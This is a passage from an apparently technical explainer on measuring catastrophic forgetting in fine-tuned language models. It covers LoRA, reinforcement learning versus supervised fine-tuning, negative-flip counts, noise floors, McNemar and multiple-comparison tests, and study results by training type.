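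Even among pretrained models, larger ones do not always forget less. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in the Pythia family of open models, where forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million weights to 0.1 nats in one with 12 billion. A rise of 0.1 nats in the loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average, while a rise of 3.1 nats means it gives about 1/22 as much. But the larger models were trained on less new text relative to their size, and they also forgot more when given more of it. The paper therefore describes forgetting in large models as "deferred rather than absent".

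Many companies fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but doesn't steer them away from directions that matter to old abilities. In the two-weight example, changing a single weight was enough to damage A. Abro and Tahir describe earlier work in which LoRA introduced new "intruder" directions into the weights that caused forgetting.

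The evidence on LoRA is mixed. In Abro and Tahir's experiments with two models and seven tasks, LoRA avoided about 86% of the damage that full fine-tuning did to scores on other benchmarks. But it also produced only about 5% of the improvements that full fine-tuning did on those benchmarks, so it seems to have changed the models less in both directions. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. So a buyer can't assume that a derivative model has kept its old abilities just because its developer used LoRA.

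### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers, usually from people or another model, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, compared the best results of each method, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

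The models made similar improvements at the new task with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. Their old scores hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning, especially when the training was on mathematics. The two methods also differed in this way on a simulated robot task.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's answers have moved from the original's:

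KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and p(y) is the probability that the fine-tuned model does. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and large if the fine-tuned model has become unlikely to give answers that the original often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so they didn't need old data.

In a small image-recognition experiment, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%.

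Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL small because it makes good answers that the model already gives more likely. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, a different correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training rewards any correct answer and keeps the balance between the two, the model ends up giving them 83% and 17% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the rarer answer pushes it towards giving that answer every time. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning finds the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. (The proof uses KL with the two models' roles reversed, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.)

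They also tested whether closeness to the original model matters more than the training method. In the image experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would change the model least. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's results. Both findings support their explanation, but they say they don't know why a larger KL damages old abilities, or whether it predicts forgetting in the largest models.

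### Later evidence on distance and training method

KL has predicted forgetting less well in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but on another, a larger KL often went with less forgetting. The results on both datasets are tentative because each comparison had only six data points.

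Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, offer a reason why the prediction might fail. They show that KL limits the possible loss on an old task if it is measured on that task's inputs. Measured there, it also has approximately the same form as the damage formula. KL measured on the new task's inputs is a good substitute only when the old and new inputs are similar. A model could therefore change little on legal questions and a lot on arithmetic.

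They also trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence, and compared its average accuracy just after learning each task with its accuracy at the end:

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

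Models trained with reinforcement learning lost considerably less of their old abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their loss of 11 to 14 points is still serious. We therefore can't assume that a derivative model has kept its old abilities just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question whether the training method matters as much as earlier comparisons suggested. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tool use at two settings. The model trained with the lower learning rate and fewer examples per training step scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of its average score on older abilities. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have chosen the more damaging setting. Joshi and colleagues also repeated a comparison from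 *Retaining by Doing* and found settings at which supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

Learning from the model's own answers still had some advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example solution. After they chose settings that balanced learning and retention, the two methods performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to the choice of settings, so it is probably safer for a developer who can't test many.

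Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that wouldn't require testing old abilities. Neither how far the weights moved nor the loss on the new task differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. Testing a few old abilities worked better. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A small set is useful for limiting average forgetting, but it could easily miss the loss of a narrow ability.

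## Comparing two models item by item

A narrow loss can go unseen even on a benchmark that tests for it. If a new model fails 30 items that the old one passed, and passes 30 that the old one failed, their scores are identical. To find the losses, a tester needs both models' results on every item. Published scores rarely include these, but anyone who can run both models can record them. The comparison has six steps:

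1. Fix the harness, prompts, thinking budget and token limit.
2. Run both models on the same items, at least three times each.
3. Compare the old model's runs with one another. The share of items whose result changes is the noise floor.
4. Count losses and gains separately.
5. Test whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat the count and the test for each subject, and allow for the number of subjects tested.

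### Negative flips

Counting losses in this way became a research topic in image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) imagine photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some photos that the old version got right. They call each such error a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all images that have one.

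They found that negative flips are common even between equally accurate models. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images and corrects errors on as many. Replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with one of these networks still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

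Models tend to fail on the same items, so there are fewer negative flips than there would be if their mistakes were unrelated. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the old network was right on 69.8% of images and the new one was wrong on 30.3%. Unrelated mistakes would have produced negative flips on 21.1% of images (0.698 × 0.303), but the actual figure was 6.4%. Training the new network to imitate the old one, especially on images that the old one got right, reduced negative flips to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged.

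Later papers extended the idea. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also counts losses of robustness, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) cites a 2021 study of the same problem in language-processing models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compare language models before and after post-training in the same way, counting each negative flip as forgetting. They mention another precedent, a 2019 study in which Toneva and colleagues tracked the examples that a network learned and later got wrong during a single training run.

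### Measuring the noise floor

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, using 25,282 items from six benchmarks. Repeating the same command changed the result on 1.31% of items, or about 330, while accuracy moved by only 0.02 points.

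They made the same comparison for several compressed versions of the model:

| What changed | Items with a different result | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a second run) | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| The type of graphics processor | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
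| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 | Below 0.00001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing losses outnumber gains by at least this much if the two versions were equally accurate. The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same number of results, but losses clearly outnumbered gains in only one of them. A large number of changed items is therefore not enough to show that a version was damaged.

The noise floor is much higher when the model chooses its words with some randomness, as in most ordinary use. When Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.3, about 20% of the results on MMLU-Pro changed in each run. They also cite a study of reasoning models in which overall accuracy changed by up to 9% under changes that should have made no difference. A tester therefore can't reuse a noise floor measured on another model or benchmark.

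*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Three runs on the same 500 items are therefore not equivalent to one run on 1,500 items, and a test that treats them as equivalent will too often indicate damage where there is none.

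A simple way to combine the runs is to take each model's majority result on each item. A stricter way is to count a loss only if the old model passed in every run and the new model failed in every run. This misses abilities that have only become less reliable, but the losses it finds are unlikely to be noise.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, as the number of losses divided by the number of items. They define BT, short for backward transfer, as the number of gains divided by the number of items. If a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after further training, then

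F − BT = a_pre − a_post

A one-point drop in accuracy could therefore mean that F is 1% and BT is 0%, or that F is 6% and BT is 5%.

On a multiple-choice test, some losses are only lucky guesses that turned into unlucky ones. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so the share of items that the model got right by luck is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the expected losses from guessing:

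F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

Corrected forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, with no gains. Raw forgetting is 10%. The correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues gave "about 6%" for this example in October 2025, and the version published in 2026 repeats that figure, but their formula gives 8%.

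The correction for gains has the same value as the one for forgetting, because the formula is the same with the two accuracies swapped. Correcting both therefore doesn't change the difference between forgetting and gain unless one of them reaches zero.

The first assumption, that the model guesses uniformly, fails when the model can rule out some options. If it always narrows four options to two, k is effectively 2, so the correction rises to 6% and corrected forgetting falls to 4%. The assumption also fails if the model favours a particular letter when it doesn't know the answer.

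The second assumption is that guesses before and after training are independent. A model that guessed B before may well guess B again. Guessing then causes fewer losses than the formula predicts, and the correction hides some real forgetting. The formula can also predict too few losses from guessing. In the example, it gives a lucky guess a 30% chance of becoming wrong, the same as any other item. But if the model still doesn't know the answer and makes a fresh guess, it has a 75% chance of being wrong. Guessing would then cause losses on 5% of the items instead of 2%.

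Harmon and colleagues checked their correction against repeated runs. They counted an item as lost only if the old model got it right in both of two runs and the new model got it wrong in both of two runs. They then calculated these losses as a share of all the items on which each model's two runs agreed. This measure was highly correlated with the corrected one across nearly 100 subsets of their benchmarks. This supports using the correction to see where forgetting is worse, but it doesn't show that any particular percentage is exact.

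A tester who has several runs shouldn't subtract both the noise floor and the guessing correction from the losses. Some of the old model's guesses change from run to run, so the noise floor already includes part of the effect of guessing.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

If two models are equally accurate, an item on which they differ is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this in 1947. It ignores the items that both models passed or both failed, and calculates

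(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains)

A result above 3.84 has a probability of about 5% if the models are equally accurate.

Suppose accuracy on 500 items falls from 90% to 89%, with 30 losses and 25 gains. The statistic is (30 − 25)²/(30 + 25), or 0.45, which is far too low to show a decline. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. This makes the test more conservative and lowers the statistic here to 0.29.

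The models may still differ in accuracy. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 3.9 points to a rise of 1.9, so the test doesn't rule out a decline that many users would care about.

When few items have changed, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does this to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. With a small sample, the result must be very lopsided to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the smallest result that passes is six losses and no gains (p = 0.03). *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would reject flawed engineering problems under different versions of a prompt. In one comparison of 20 problems, the model rejected 11 only under the first version and none only under the second, which gives p = 0.00098. In another, the split was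 four to none, which gives p = 0.12.

These p-values are two-sided, so they count an equally large imbalance in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to detect declines. A one-sided test halves the p-value when losses outnumber gains, so a tester should choose between the two tests before looking at the results.

Comparing results item by item also makes small declines easier to detect. Two models tested on the same items get many of the same ones wrong, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for two versions of a model that are about 50% accurate and differ on 10% of items, treating the scores as independent makes the uncertainty in their difference look about 2.2 times larger than it is.

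### Looking for losses in one subject

In the 500-item example, suppose that 40 of the items are about tax law, and that they include 12 of the losses and none of the gains. The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. If the old model got 38 of the 40 right, the new one gets 26, so accuracy on tax law drops from 95% to 65%. This drop is hard to see in the overall score because gains outnumber losses 25 to 18 on the other 460 items.

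Testing many subjects makes false alarms more likely. If a benchmark has 12 subjects and none has really declined, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). There are two common ways to correct for this:

- The Holm method, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.
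- The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the second with 2 × 0.05/12, the third with 3 × 0.05/12, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes, and aims to keep the average share of false alarms among these below 5%.

Suppose that one subject has 12 losses and no gains, another has 8 losses and no gains, and a third has 10 losses and one gain. Their p-values are 0.0005, 0.008 and 0.012. If the other nine subjects show no sign of a change, the Holm method flags only the first subject, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to deciding which subjects to test further, and Holm to announcing that a model has lost an ability.

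Kübler and colleagues propose another test, which takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and simulates how strong that evidence would be by chance. One compressed version of Llama was only 0.11 points less accurate overall, and a test on all the items together was not significant (p = 0.21), but the proposed test gave p = 0.014. Because they tested many compressed versions, one such result could still be a coincidence.

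Testers should define the subjects before they see the results, because with enough failures, someone can nearly always find a group of items that looks damaged, such as "questions that mention a date". To check an unexpected pattern, testers should write new items of that kind and run both models on them.

### When the old model passes nearly everything

A saturated benchmark leaves far more room for losses than for gains. A model that scores 96% on 500 items fails 20, so its successor can gain at most 20 items but lose up to 480.

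A model with a perfect score may still fail sometimes. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 items in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If a model passes all 300, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that its failure rate on items of this kind is below about 1%. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1, all of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved, the exact limit is 7.4%.

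| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The ordinary formula for the standard error gives zero for a perfect score, so it isn't useful here. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* reports for its accuracies, doesn't have this problem. For 300 passes out of 300, it allows a failure rate of up to 1.3%, slightly higher than the figure in the table because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

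Showing that a new model is worse than the old one can take many more items, and the number depends on how many results change between them. From Kübler and colleagues' formula, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline if the number of items is about

6.2 × (share of items that change) / (drop in accuracy)²

Detecting a one-point drop requires about 1,900 items if 3% of results change between the two models, and about 6,200 if 10% do. Detecting a five-point drop requires about 250 items, even if 10% of results change. A saturated benchmark of a few hundred items is therefore a reasonable check for serious damage, but it will usually miss a one-point decline.

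Each subject also needs enough items of its own. With 12 subjects and the Holm method, a subject on its own with no gains needs at least nine losses before it counts as damaged. In a subject with 40 items, that is a drop of at least 22.5 percentage points.

### Which items to keep

Running a large benchmark on every new model is expensive, so a tester may want to run only the most useful items. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items whose results are unlikely to change, because they add expense without affecting McNemar's test. The researchers ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and 5,604 items gave the same result every time. The remaining items, little more than half the set, contained 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit attention and stored context.

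This is good advice for checking compression, which disturbs the whole model slightly and so mostly affects items that were already uncertain. It is riskier for checking further training, which can destroy an ability that was completely reliable. If a model passed an item ten times out of ten before training and fails it ten times out of ten afterwards, the change is very unlikely to be noise. Even in the compression tests, 11% to 14% of the changes were on items that had never changed before.

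A test set for finding abilities the new model has lost should include the items the old model passes every time. It can leave out items the old model always fails, because they can't show a loss. The tester should also check the remaining items for wrong answer keys and leaked answers, and include enough items for each ability users depend on.

Choosing items that the old model passed creates a bias, because some of those passes were luck. In the earlier example of 500 equally difficult items, the old model would pass about 23 items on the first run and fail them on the second. An equally good new model would also fail about 23 of the items the old model passed on its first run, and every one would look like a loss. To avoid this, the tester should use one set of runs to choose the items, then run the old model again for the comparison.

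### Errors that look like forgetting

The harness can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer in the model's output. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained for programming sometimes put the right answer inside a piece of code, or gave the number itself when the test asked for a letter. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to read the answers instead of a fixed text pattern. This reduced the apparent forgetting of one outlier, a mathematics model, but didn't change the overall trends. Qwen was also given the correct answer, which could make it too lenient, so it is worth checking a sample by hand. Thede and colleagues separately measure how often the harness can read a model's output, so that a change in format isn't mistaken for a loss of knowledge.

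Software faults can have much larger effects. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, so they concluded that the original software probably had a bug. A sudden drop in accuracy across every subject is a reason to read some of the answers before attributing it to the model's weights.

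Using different prompts for the two models can create apparent losses or hide real ones, but using the same prompt isn't always fair either. Harmon and colleagues first used a plain instruction to test models that had been trained further on code and mathematics, and found what looked like severe forgetting. Much of it disappeared when they added a few worked examples to the prompt to show the format. When no single prompt suits both models, a tester can choose one that suits each, run both models with both prompts, and report all four results.

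Comparing a single run of each model can also mislead, because the differences include noise as well as real losses. Harmon and colleagues used at least three runs on every dataset, and Thede and colleagues evaluated every model three times.

Average scores can hide forgetting when gains on some items offset losses on others. Harmon and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code seemed to have forgotten little when they compared average scores, but a moderate amount when they counted the items it no longer answered correctly. The share of items lost is always at least as large as the drop in the average, even when the extra losses are only noise, so the tester has to compare it with the share lost between two runs of the old model. If the old model loses 4% of items on a second run and the new model loses 5%, most of that 5% is probably noise.

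## How much ability each kind of further training costs

Harmon and colleagues made this item-by-item comparison for almost 30 openly available models. They tested each model, and the earlier model it was trained from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks that divide into nearly 100 subjects. The table gives losses and gains as shares of all items, after the correction for lucky guesses. "B" stands for a billion weights.

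| Further training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Instruction tuning after more pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0% | 7.4–9.3% |
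| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, 7B to 32B | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

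Some of every loss is noise, because the models answered with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.6). The smallest loss in the table gives a rough idea of how much. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it, since it hardly improved even on the mathematics it was trained for. If they are right, a loss of about 1% in a strong 32B model is not evidence of forgetting. The noise is probably greater in smaller models, which tend to assign lower probabilities to their answers.

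### More pretraining on one subject

A developer can turn a general model into a specialist by continuing its pretraining on a large body of text from one field. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math from its Qwen2.5 models this way. At all four sizes, the code model had a net loss of between 1.3 and 3.8 points on the general tests. The losses were spread across subjects.

The mathematics model lost more. On humanities and social science items, which include history, law and psychology, it lost 20% and gained 1.6%. Surprisingly, it also lost more than it gained on mathematics items (7.5% against 4.3%). The test conditions may partly explain these losses, because this model can handle only about 4,000 tokens, while most of the others had up to 32,000 for their reasoning.

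### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has only been pretrained, to respond to requests. The general Qwen2.5 models gained more than they lost at every size. Their largest gains were in mathematics, at 16% to 19% of the items. Harmon and colleagues think that much of this was ability the base model already had, which instruction tuning made easier to bring out with an ordinary prompt. The code models lost more than they gained at every size, in some cases slightly and in others clearly.

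The losses were concentrated in two groups of tests, labelled "culture" and "knowledge" in the study. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the culture items and 20.6% of the knowledge items, compared with 5.9% of the science and technology items. These labels are broader than the tests they cover. The culture group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group combines an object-counting task, two general-knowledge sections of MMLU and a set of questions about short stories. History, law and most other academic subjects are in other groups, where losses were much smaller. The finding therefore doesn't show that instruction tuning makes models forget facts in general, but it is a good reason to retest a film-recommendation service after an update.

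### One narrow task after another

Models lose more ability when each round of training covers a single narrow task. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained several older models on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining an inference and writing headlines. No stage included data from the earlier ones. The models improved at the new tasks, but LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, which is no better than guessing among the four options for each question.

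Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B already given general instruction tuning, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. Luo and colleagues conclude that general instruction tuning helps protect a model from later forgetting. Their other pair of models doesn't fit this conclusion well. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did on knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. It still finished slightly ahead on all three because it had started higher. General instruction tuning may therefore leave a model with higher scores after later training without making it forget less.

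Harmon and colleagues note that research on forgetting generally reports heavier losses than they found in widely used models. Developers of those models usually train on a broad mixture of data, so a company that fine-tunes on one narrow task should expect a result closer to LLaMA-7B's than to those in the table above.

### Fine-tuning for law or medicine

Many companies start from a model that is already instruction-tuned and train it further for their own profession. Thede and colleagues, some of whom work for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, studied this case with seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4B to 80B. They trained each model once through 60,000 instructions and responses, half of them legal or medical and the rest general. Their test suite, CapTrack, draws on 28 benchmarks and divides abilities into three groups:

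- "Can" covers what the model can do when prompted ideally, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages.
- "Will" covers what it does by default, such as how fully it answers and what it refuses.
- "How" covers the way it carries out a task, including following instructions, using tools and keeping track of a long exchange.

The results are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. They also combine losses and gains, unlike the figures from Harmon and colleagues, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly.

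| Change after instruction tuning on legal data | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the points in a reference answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

In the "can" group, knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, mainly because of mathematics and programming. Qwen was stable in these areas but much weaker across languages. Llama's performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. The abilities at risk therefore depend on the model family.

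The choice of tests also affects what a study finds. For the 80B Qwen model described earlier, a tester who saw only the MMLU-Pro and instruction-following scores would report no forgetting and miss the 16.4% fall in multilingual robustness. The 12 benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues used are almost entirely in English, so they would probably have missed this loss too.

Some falls in the "will" group are harmless. A law firm, for example, might prefer shorter answers without emojis. The largest change of all was a 54.9% fall in Gemma's willingness to attempt tasks that lacked necessary information. Thede and colleagues created these tasks by cutting off part of a long document, so a model that declines to answer may be behaving sensibly. They acknowledge that whether such changes are harmful depends on the application.

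The legal training achieved fairly little. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models improved by about 2.3% on average after instruction tuning, mostly because Llama 3.1 8B improved by 9.6%. The 70B Llama model did not improve, and the 80B Qwen model got slightly worse. LegalBench may not measure everything the training taught, but a company can't assume it gained something useful in exchange for the abilities its model lost.

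### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Thede and colleagues also trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It measures changes in probability against a frozen copy of the original model, which helps keep the trained model close to the original.

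DPO caused much less forgetting than instruction tuning. The average change across capabilities was −2.43% for DPO and as much as −12.66% for instruction tuning. The main experiments used a learning rate five times lower for DPO, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers ran DPO again with the same learning rate, amount of data, mixture of subjects and batch size as instruction tuning. The average change was still only −2.71%. This is good evidence that the method itself matters, though the two methods necessarily learn from different kinds of data.

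On LegalBench, DPO also produced a larger average gain than instruction tuning, about 4.3%. In medicine, the results were more mixed. On a test of recognising causal claims in research papers, instruction tuning improved all seven models, while DPO made the 70B Llama model 44.7% worse. On answers to patients' questions, the DPO models beat their originals in 69% to 89% of comparisons, and the instruction-tuned models in only 9% to 42%. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, and its judgments may have been biased towards longer answers, which would put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. The DPO training data also contained examples of which medical answers people prefer.

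DPO causes a small loss on average, but the loss in a particular ability can be serious. After DPO, the Llama models' refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, and multilingual robustness fell by about 9% in the worst-affected models. A developer who chose DPO for its low average loss would still need to test both.

Thede and colleagues trained three medium-sized models on about 41,000 legal examples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The average change was about −4%, close to DPO's. The Llama model had larger losses in following instructions and keeping to a required format. These results agree with earlier evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they add only a little to it because they cover just three models trained on one subject.

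### Reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training from a base model usually produced large gains in mathematics and logic, with losses similar to those from instruction tuning. QwQ, a 32B model from Alibaba, lost 5.4% of items overall and gained 10.3%. In mathematics it gained 22.5% and lost 1.5%, but on the two culture tasks it lost 15.7% and gained only 2.9%.

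QwQ's developer emphasised reinforcement learning, while the 32B DeepSeek-R1 distilled model learned by imitating written reasoning. Both started from the same base model and had similar results, with the distilled model losing 6.0% and gaining 10.0%. Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between the two approaches that they did not report them separately. Controlled experiments favour reinforcement learning, but released models also differ in their data and many other details, so the two findings don't conflict. The method named in an announcement is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model has forgotten.

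Measured against the same starting scores, those of Qwen2.5-Math, the 7B DeepSeek-R1 distilled version lost 8.7% and gained 14.3%, while Alibaba's own 7B Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4% and gained 6.7%. According to Harmon and colleagues, the Instruct model often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. It did fail under the test conditions, but those failures may be weak evidence of what it still knew.

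Several other developers trained reasoning models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their results show the effect of different training on one starting model:

| Model | Training data | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Small set of reasoning examples | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3 | Large set, several subjects | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| OpenThinker | Large set, several subjects | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | Large set, programming | 17.7% | 6.7% |

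The narrowest training caused the largest losses, although some of the Nemotron model's apparent losses were correct answers in the wrong format. The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. OpenThinker3 lost only slightly more than s1.1. Among models trained from the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, OpenThinker2 lost 2.9% with a large dataset, while the three models with small datasets lost 2.6% to 3.9%.

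The largest loss in the study was in OpenMath2, an 8B model trained on mathematics, which lost the ability to answer 28.8% of the items. That is more than half of the roughly 54% it could answer without guessing before this training. Harmon and colleagues list it among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting scores match those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so it probably never had general instruction tuning.

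### Whether larger models lose less

The three main studies differ on how model size affects forgetting. Luo and colleagues found that it increased as models grew from 1.1B to 7.1B parameters, Harmon and colleagues found that it usually decreased as models grew from 3B to 32B, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between 4B and 80B. Much of the difference comes from how each study measured forgetting and which models it compared.

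Luo and colleagues calculated the drop in a score as a percentage of its starting value, averaged over the five stages of training. On MMLU, this rose from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.4% for the largest. But all the models started close to the 25% that guessing would earn:

| BLOOMZ | MMLU, before and after | Reading, before and after | Share of the above-guessing reading score lost |
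|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 73% |
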